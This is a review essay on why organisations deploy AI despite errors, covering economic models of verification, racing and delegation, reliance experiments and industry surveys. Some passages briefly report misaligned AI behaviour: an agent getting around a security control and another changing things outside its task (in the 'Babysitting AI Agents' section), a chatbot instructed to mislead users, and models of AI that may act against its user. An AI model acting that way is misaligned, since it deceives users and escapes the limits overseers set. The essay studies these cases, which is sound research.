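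Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on the cost of verifying work. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result to fall far less, because it depends on people's time and experience. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work enters what the paper calls the "runaway risk zone", where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable. Firms then find it profitable to deploy unverified systems, because they keep the gains and share the risk with everyone else.

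Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect human skills to decline as AI takes over the work, which would leave fewer people able to check it. If another AI does the checking instead, it may have the same blind spots as the first.

People stop checking in the parcel example because the AI has become good enough, and in the runaway risk zone because checking has become too expensive. Only the runaway risk zone supports the view that unreliable AI is deployed anyway, and it depends on the deployer escaping most of the cost of failure. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters. Under such rules, deploying an unverified system may no longer be profitable, and a firm would need either a more reliable system or a way to check the one it has.

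### When better AI gets less work

According to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), more capable AI can also lead a firm to deploy less of it. This is because organisations tend to give more capable systems more access to data and more authority to act, so an attacker who takes over such a system can do more damage. In the threshold model, *L* rises with the quality of the AI.

The firm in Choi's model chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

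(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*,

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm has prepared its own processes, and λ measures how damaging a breach is. The first two terms are the productivity gain, which tails off as deployment spreads. The third is the probability of a breach times its damage, and the last is the security bill. When λθ is above 1, the most profitable level of deployment works out as θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). With λ = 4 and μ = 6, raising capability from 1 to 4 reduces deployment from 4 units to 3, and it gets back to 4 only when capability reaches 9.

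This result depends on the assumption that more capable systems get more access. If the firm limits each system to the data and permissions its task requires, better AI always leads to more deployment in this model. Choi presents the assumption as a description of firms whose controls lag behind their AI, and doesn't claim that it holds everywhere. The model also concerns capability rather than reliability. If a system became more reliable without gaining access, θ would rise or the risk of a breach would fall, and the firm would have no reason to cut back deployment. But organisations may well trust a more reliable system with more access, and its remaining failures could then do more damage.

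### Races between developers

The decisions discussed so far are those of organisations that use AI. Developers of powerful AI face a more extreme version, since being first may be very valuable and a failure may harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first such system.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is the hostility between teams. At *h* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

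A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but its win is more likely to end in disaster. Each team cuts safety until these two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*nh*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own victory risky.

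Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous too. These are the probabilities of disaster that the model's formulas give for maximum hostility and μ = 2, which means that natural differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
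| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to beat a larger field. At μ = 10, the probability of a disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

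Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the finding about information depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck, so that a small lead gives only a somewhat better chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is then less dangerous than private knowledge, unless small leads are close to decisive. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from rivals who find they are close. They model states racing for military technology, and one of their examples is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help develop it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

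Rivalry doesn't always lead to early deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the state that is behind leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or the state behind isn't very capable. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. Players also responded to whether their opponent had just chosen it.

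In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because losing the race is bad for them. The winner can't shift the damage onto others, since a disaster hurts it as badly as anyone. Liability would therefore help less than it does with the parcel company, and a large enough disaster might leave nobody to sue. Less hostility between the teams reduces the risk in every version of the model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest between labs and how much from each lab ignoring the harm to others. In Gan's scenario, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research effort for all three labs, at the level that best served their joint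 interest, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Removing only the contest, so that each lab still ignores the risk to the others, closes over 90% of that gap. The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two causes is removed first, and averaged over both orders it is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

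These figures follow from Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so a lab can't lose business by being unsafe. Within the model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%, but a common speed limit lowers it far more. The race also slows to the coordinated pace if all labs publish their findings at once, because no lab can then get ahead.

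### Safety gains spent on more risk

In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed and labs choose only their speed. Robert Trager and colleagues model what happens when a discovery makes safety cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, in which a developer can build a more powerful system by accepting more risk. In one scenario, researchers find an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and share it with everyone, but some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

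Better alignment methods may not make deployed systems safer because of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer activity by taking more risks. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of a serious failure to match its rivals' performance, and an alignment method cuts that to 5%. The company could keep its system as it is, or build a more powerful one with a 10% chance of failure. If its rivals build more powerful systems, it may have to follow. Risk compensation usually offsets only part of the safety gain from seat belts and bicycle helmets, but in this model competition can offset all of it. Total risk can even rise, although Modeling Cooperation considers that very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

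The result changes if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. A company at this boundary can't trade extra safety for extra performance, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there. In the model, safety research therefore helps most when developers are reckless, and a small improvement may achieve nothing when they are fairly careful. A large enough improvement helps in both cases, because careful developers eventually reach the boundary too.

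The parcel company and the pharmacy chain differ in much the same way. The parcel company was already using AI as much as it could, so better AI only reduced the damage. The pharmacy chain was holding back because of the risk, so it used more AI when the AI improved. People who say that unreliable AI gets deployed anyway are describing the careless deployer in both models, and they are right that making AI safer has almost no downside in that case.

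The model leaves out that safety research might make more powerful systems feasible, which would move the boundary outwards and bring back some risk compensation. Compensation is worse when a failure harms others and when there is no regulation, so liability or a legal limit on risk could preserve more of the gain. Spending decisions can also link safety and performance, without any new discovery. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who divide one budget between the two, and examine how the price of computing power affects how much they spend on safety.

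### When delegation is rational

The threshold model treats every failure as a mistake that does some amount of harm. An AI whose goals differ from its user's needs a different model, because it may use its abilities against the user. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* shows why delegating particular tasks to an AI doesn't require the near-perfect alignment needed to delegate every kind of decision. It weighs how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and its "reach", meaning the options it can find that the user can't.

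In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values that aren't in the box, but he also values the contents differently. Half the time he acts as if the payoff were 4 higher than it is for Alice, and half the time as if it were 3 lower. If Bob shared Alice's values, letting him decide would give her an average of 2.33. With his actual values she gets 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself.

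Access to more options can outweigh much larger differences between an agent and its user. In another example, Bob shares Alice's values and beliefs but can open two good boxes that she can't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 acting for herself and 1.9 if Bob acts for her. She would still gain if he kept 1 for himself each time. Similarly, an AI that could find drugs no human chemist would think of might be worth using despite some mismatch in its goals. Access to more options can also do harm if the extra options are bad for the user.

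This theory supports both sides. A user who is close to indifferent, like Alice with the single box, will delegate if the AI becomes slightly better aligned. A user whose AI can do valuable things that nobody else can do will delegate across a wide range of alignment levels. The theory describes what a perfectly rational user should do, given her beliefs about the AI. It counts only the user's own gains and losses, so an organisation that shifts damage onto others could rationally delegate to a system that it would find unacceptable if it bore all the damage itself.

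In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a user who has no idea whether the AI shares their goals. For example, a hospital might have a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. It knows the success rate in each age group but not which individuals will benefit. An AI with access to patients' records could pick out those who would benefit or, if misaligned, those who would be harmed. The hospital judges each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst possible outcomes, counting +1 for a treatment that helps, −1 for one that harms, and 0 for no treatment.

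Suppose that 4/9 of the patients in a group would benefit from treatment, and that the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If it lets the AI use unrestricted data to choose 4/9 of the patients for treatment, the best outcome is +4/9 and the worst is −4/9. The weighted average is −1/9, so treating nobody is better. But the hospital can limit the data so that at least a third of the patients in any subgroup the AI can identify would benefit, and let the AI choose only a sixth of the group. The best outcome is then +1/6, the worst is −1/18, and the weighted average is +1/36, so the hospital gains by using an AI it doesn't trust.

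The hospital first relies on the AI for groups whose success rate is close to one half, where the hospital's own knowledge helps least. In an example with three age groups, a hospital that grows more cautious withdraws the AI first from the group with a 1/10 success rate, then from the one with 7/10 and last from the one with 4/9. A hospital that becomes less worried about the worst case extends the AI's role in the opposite order and gives it more informative data. If better alignment research eases such worries, it leads to more delegation, contrary to the insensitivity reading. But distrust narrows the AI's use at first, and the hospital refuses the AI only when distrust is strong.

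Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and that the hospital decides once, without learning from results. In their main model, the hospital also gives harm to patients as much weight as benefit, so it treats patients who have more than a one-half chance of benefiting. They show that this threshold falls if the hospital gives harm less weight. A hospital that counted only a fifth of the harm would treat anyone with more than a 17% chance of benefiting. The groups it was unsure about, which it would hand to the AI first, would then be ones in which most patients stood to be harmed.

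### Delegating to settle a dispute

Organisations might also want aligned AI because its advice is harder to change. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested how easily business pressure could change a language model's advice in 20 scenarios. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must decide whether to halt production. Park then told the models that the company faced a financial crisis, pressure from shareholders or strong competition. When Meta's Llama 3.1 had at first favoured the cautious option, this pressure changed its majority recommendation in 67% of cases before alignment training and 9% after it. The pressure changed the recommendation in 25% of such cases for a small OpenAI model and 2% for a small Anthropic one.

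Park suggests that this stubbornness could itself lead organisations to delegate more decisions to an AI. Managers who can't agree whether to put safety or speed first use up time and goodwill on the argument. If they give the decision to an AI whose developer has already trained it to favour safety, the AI acts as a tie-breaker and turns a political dispute into a technical result. They would keep the decisions where they want discretion. On this view, alignment increases delegation even if it doesn't improve accuracy, and organisations disproportionately hand over contested decisions. An organisation that does this for years may lose the ability to settle such disputes itself.

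Park's experiments measure the models' advice. Neither the experiments nor the paper's formal model includes the decision to delegate, so this part is conjecture. Liability could make managers more or less willing to delegate. They remain responsible for a decision even when the vendor's training largely determined it, which might make them want to decide for themselves. But a manager who expects to be blamed might prefer to be able to say that the system recommended the decision.

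## Experiments on whether people keep relying on systems that err

In an experiment, researchers can give some people a reliable AI and others an unreliable one while keeping the task, price and rules the same. This is a small-scale version of the two-worlds comparison that the insensitivity reading requires. Psychologists ran such experiments with simpler algorithms before chatbots were common, and their two best-known findings seem to contradict each other.

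### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human to forecast things such as students' performance and airport traffic. Participants' pay depended on how well their chosen forecaster did. Those who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a human who was worse at the task. This was true even of people who had seen the algorithm beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They call this algorithm aversion.

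Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments and found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals relied less on the algorithm and lost accuracy as a result.

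The findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues varied where people thought the advice came from, while Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the algorithm fail. People may expect a lot from an algorithm and then overreact to its mistakes. If organisations behave the same way, visible errors could stop them from using an AI even for work it would do better than their current staff.

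A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, described by MIT Sloan, offers another way to reconcile these findings. It suggests that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a person. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think the aversion depends heavily on context and often stems from how researchers study it.

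People's choice between an AI and a human often depends on how well the AI performs relative to the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from an influential 2019 paper and found that patients preferred a human medical provider only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI did better, they clearly preferred the AI. The 2019 paper had concluded that patients always prefer a human.

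### A market with bad AIs in it

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how the reliability of AI systems affects whether people delegate to them. In the experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers varied how many of the ten were bad and didn't tell participants the number. After each decision, participants found out whether the answer was right, and they earned about 10 pence if it was.

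| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Share of decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 33% |

Delegation fell by roughly 6 percentage points for every 10 points of accuracy the systems lost, which is evidence against the view that people are insensitive to accuracy. But participants didn't respond strongly enough to maximize their earnings. If people answering alone would be right about 55% of the time, as the researchers assumed, maximizing earnings would have meant delegating everything in the first market and nothing in the last. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved with practice.

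Half of the participants in the table saw a label with each system's tested accuracy. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. The labels had no significant effect on how much people delegated, but they led people to choose better systems and so earn more, except where nine of the ten systems were bad.

Erlei and colleagues told another 30 people exactly which system was the good one among nine bad ones. This group delegated 58% of decisions to the AI, compared with 33% for people without that information. Although the AI was right 90% of the time, they still made the other 42% of decisions themselves and earned about a fifth less than they would have by delegating everything.

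### Whether people find out about the errors

Participants in that experiment always learned whether the answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, which people get right only about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. For some participants the chatbot was right in all four of the first conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed participants' minds.

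| Participants in the fifth conversation | Persuaded by a chatbot that had been right four times | Persuaded by a chatbot that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, and told the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, and never told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, and told | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, and never told | 38% | 48% |

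People who learned the correct answers relied much less on the bad chatbot than on the other one. Those who didn't relied on both about equally (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from one experiment in which researchers randomly chose which of the 420 participants would learn the answers. Reliance generally started high, before people had evidence that the chatbot was accurate, and fell as they saw evidence of errors.

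Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. They had noticed its errors, and rated it as wrong far more often than other participants rated the good chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely as instructions to mislead. If users generally can't tell error from deception, they have no basis for reacting differently to the two.

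The chatbot's arguments made a large difference. Conversations with it persuaded 42% of people, while a bare statement of which answer was correct persuaded 17%. In another experiment, participants talked to either OpenAI's GPT-5 or a person, and always learned the correct answers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively. A mixed record therefore reduced GPT-5's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', as Dietvorst and colleagues would have expected, but GPT-5 still persuaded at least as many people as they did.

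The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because these chatbots were trying to persuade people by any means, which ordinary assistants don't do, and Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over to normal use, because it depends on whether people can check the advice.

People also learn slowly from feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. An estimate that should have fallen from 80% to 60%, for example, would typically have fallen to about 70%. Participants also carried their impressions over to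 unrelated tasks. Someone who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People may therefore trust a chatbot that writes well with tasks it does badly, at least for a while.

### Plausible mistakes and warnings

Training doesn't always prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one of the two groups. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. They may have consulted it as often as the other group because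 they couldn't tell it was flawed, so the similar rates don't show that physicians were indifferent to reliability.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers. The 77 participants used the answers to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

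General warnings seem to do little to reduce reliance on systems that err. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases if they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% if they didn't. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The students were also already sceptical, giving the advice about half the weight that participants in similar earlier studies did, so the warning had little overreliance to correct. A warning that every chatbot makes mistakes also doesn't help users tell a good system from a bad one, unlike the accuracy labels in Erlei and colleagues' market.

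Better AI can make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality and found that those with the better AI judged job applicants less accurately. The title refers to the proposed explanation that people put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right. Like the parcel company that stopped paying for checks when its AI improved, recruiters with the better AI delegated more of their judgment to it. A count of AI users would miss this response to reliability, because the recruiters had an AI tool either way.

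### What users do after a failure

Experienced users often keep using a system that has failed them, but supervise it differently. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 regular users of AI agents descriptions of failures, such as an agent ignoring instructions or continuing to run without making progress. Those who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to keep delegating, by almost a point on a five-point scale.

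This doesn't show that failures make people more willing to delegate, because people who delegate a lot run into more failures, and anyone who gave up on agents after a bad experience wouldn't have been in the study. The participants' accounts of what they did next are more informative. One user, whose agent had changed things outside its task, threw the work away, redid it by hand, and began reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. That user was still somewhat likely to delegate again, so the agent stayed in use, but the user delegated less to it.

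Mittal and colleagues found that participants considered an agent getting around a security control to be among the most serious failures, and that it reduced their willingness to delegate significantly more than other failures did. This somewhat supports the idea that misaligned behaviour deters users more than honest error does, provided they learn of it. But participants also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

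*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust, but only two people said they had cut back their use. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted the AI completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right.

People are also more willing to use a system when they can correct it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that participants acting as competing firms in a market game delegated pricing to an algorithm more often when they could override it.

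### Taking risks to beat a rival

The pricing game involves competition, but the algorithm wasn't dangerous to use. An experiment on AI races more closely resembles the situation of a firm that takes risks to get ahead, although its participants were developing a technology rather than handing work to it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* matched 338 people in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for more immediate pay. Every unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all the money earned in the game. This chance could reach 60% for some pairs and 90% for others.

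Players chose the unsafe option about equally often in both groups. They may have cared more about their rival than about the size of the risk, since they made unsafe choices more often after their rival had made one. But the researchers found the effects of rivalry in exploratory analyses, after the main predictions had failed. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have paid more attention to the risk without one. A test of the threshold model's competitive penalty would need to vary both the AI's reliability and the presence of a rival.

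### From individuals to organisations

The professionals in these experiments were physicians, recruiters and forecasters, who judge individual cases. Managers and officials who choose a system for a whole organisation face different incentives. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' market had little reason to use an AI except its accuracy, because it saved them some effort but no wages, and they lost money on every wrong answer. In the threshold model, their saving was close to zero and they bore all the damage from mistakes. A firm that saves a salary and passes most of the damage on to customers should care less about reliability than these participants did.

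Organisations could also respond more strongly than individuals, because they can test a system on thousands of cases and calculate its error rate. But they may not do so. Reporters, not the city, revealed the errors of New York's chatbot. An agency that never hears from the people it misinforms is in much the same position as Jones and colleagues' participants who never learned the correct answers. Complaints, audits and lawsuits provide feedback, but often months later.

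*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice, though it warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. Staff who are paid by the number of cases they close may check AI advice less than these experiments suggest.

Higher stakes needn't make people avoid AI. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered an experiment in which they expect people to pay more for AI access as the penalty for wrong answers rises. That makes sense if the AI makes fewer mistakes than its users, whereas the threshold model assumed that it makes more.

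Organisations can also underuse a reliable system, like the participants who kept 42% of decisions for themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. The firms that used algorithms may have been better run in other ways, but the survey gives no reason to think that budget pressure and competition are enough to make firms adopt a tool as soon as it works.

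## Surveys and usage records: how much work organisations hand to AI

Surveys reach the managers who choose AI systems for whole organisations, whereas experiments mostly test individuals. Some recent surveys seem to show that firms keep buying AI that has already disappointed them. Sinch, which carries businesses' messages and calls to their customers, polled 2,527 business leaders in ten countries about AI agents that deal with customers. According to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 74% of the organisations that had deployed such agents had shut one down or rolled one back. Yet 98% of those polled were increasing their investment in AI, as ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports.

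### Rollbacks and rising budgets

A firm that withdraws a faulty agent takes work away from AI, at least temporarily, so the 74% figure is evidence against the view that organisations keep using unreliable AI despite its flaws. However, the figure doesn't distinguish brief withdrawals from permanent ones. Hallucinations and risks to the brand accounted for only about three in ten rollbacks. The leading cause was exposure of customers' personal data, and some firms withdrew agents because they couldn't audit what the agents had done.

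Much of the money firms spend on AI goes towards fixing its faults, so higher spending doesn't show that they are indifferent to those faults. ITPro reports that 75% of those polled were investing in trust, security and compliance, compared with 63% in AI technology. Sinch found that 84% of engineering teams spent at least half their time on safety controls. This is the spending one would expect if unreliability limits what firms can do with AI.

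The rollback rate was even higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch thinks these organisations monitor their agents more closely and so notice failures that others miss. More technical leaders (77%) than business leaders (69%) reported a rollback. Sinch reported a rate of 63% in North America and 90% in France.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that the best predictor of a firm's success with AI agents is how satisfied it is with that infrastructure. It bases this on a correlation of 0.52 between firms' satisfaction and their confidence in their AI. But Sinch also points out that confident firms don't have fewer failures, so confidence is a poor measure of success.

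### Trust after hallucinations

Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals, 68% of whom had personally seen AI hallucinate in a way that could have affected operations. In most of these cases the team caught the errors in time, but 16% of respondents said their team hadn't. Even so, 49% of the most advanced AI users said they fully trusted AI output that influences IT decisions.

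The 68% is for all IT professionals, while the 49% is for only the most advanced users. Of the IT professionals, 55% said they would never rely on AI without human review in a severe incident, and 52% said the same about telling executives what had happened. Yet about half reported using AI that isolates risky devices or restarts services by itself. This roughly fits the threshold model, since restarting a service unnecessarily usually wastes a few minutes, while a wrong decision in a major outage can do great harm. Ivanti sells software that automates such work, and its report recommends automating more of it.

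Splunk, which sells monitoring software, found a similar split among 2,050 IT and engineering staff. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% frequently used agents to work out why their systems had failed, but about a quarter never let agents write new code. More than half had no way to measure whether the agents' diagnoses were right. Those teams may care about reliability, but they can't tell whether the agents' error rate is one they would accept.

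The same survey can show both reliance on AI and caution about it. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, a company that sells software for building AI systems. Hallucinations and other agent errors had disrupted operations for 59% of their teams in the past year. Yet 86% relied on agents daily, and 72% would approve an agent's critical decision even if they couldn't review its reasoning. But 52% of organisations had delayed AI deployments over worries that included opaque reasoning, and only 11% of the executives thought agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring.

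AI's mistakes do harm the organisations that use it. NewsDrum's *Agentic Era* reports a survey by the IT services company Infosys in which 77% of organisations had lost money through AI incidents and 53% had suffered damage to their reputation. Organisations are therefore probably not completely indifferent to errors. But the 77% would include a firm that lost $1,000 while its customers lost $1 million, so it doesn't show how much of the loss falls on the organisations themselves.

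### How many organisations let AI act alone

Estimates of how many organisations let AI act alone range from 10% to 77%, largely because surveys ask different questions. The 10% figure comes from the IT services company Tata Consultancy Services, whose results the Russian trade site Sostav describes. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* reports a survey of executives by HFS Research and Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) gives the results of a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The 77% figure is for security staff and comes from Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams*.

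| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services, over 1,300 leaders | Their organisation lets agents decide alone across several business functions | 10% |
| Genpact and HFS, 545 executives | Their organisation is comfortable giving agents broad autonomy | 22% |
| Vanson Bourne, 3,600 managers | Their team's AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
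| Ivanti, security staff | They are at least somewhat comfortable letting AI act without human review | 77% |

A firm whose only unsupervised software resets passwords overnight could belong to the majority in every row of this table. It has AI that acts within set rules without review, but it doesn't let agents decide alone in several functions and wouldn't give them broad autonomy. Vanson Bourne's figures also include robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats a fixed series of steps, and leaving that unsupervised is very different from letting a language model decide on refunds.

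The Genpact survey also found that nearly 80% of organisations ran agents under supervision, with people giving final approval to most actions. The biggest barriers to autonomy were regulatory exposure, reputational damage, lack of explainability and unclear accountability. These are mostly about what happens to the firm when an agent fails, and a more reliable agent would fail less often. But a third of respondents named unprepared business processes as the top obstacle to adopting agents, and better AI wouldn't necessarily fix those. None of these surveys asked how much more work the organisation would hand over if the AI made half as many mistakes, which is the question that matters most for the insensitivity reading.

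The companies behind these surveys sell AI, software to manage it, or help with installing it. They all benefit from reporting that nearly everyone is adopting AI and few have it under control, because customers who fear falling behind or lack control over their AI have more reason to buy. Managers may also describe official policy instead of practice. In Ivanti's survey of IT staff, 85% said every AI agent and workflow had a named person accountable for it, but only 42% said that accountability was clear. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% of managers believed their staff used AI output without checking it, regardless of the rules.

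### Official and academic surveys

Government statisticians and academics have less commercial interest in the results, but they have mostly measured whether firms use AI at all. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Using data released in November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimates that the share, weighted by employment, was 11% and had recently fallen by a percentage point. Adoption had fallen sharply at businesses with more than 250 employees.

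*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 (summarised in Japanese in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the executives could count any use of AI, while some firms may not regard an AI-drafted email as part of producing goods or services. Klement, in *High hopes*, notes that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in under a year.

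Most of this use was light. The executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, 28% of them never used it, and more than 90% of the firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. A firm can therefore count as an AI user in these statistics even if it hands almost no work to AI.

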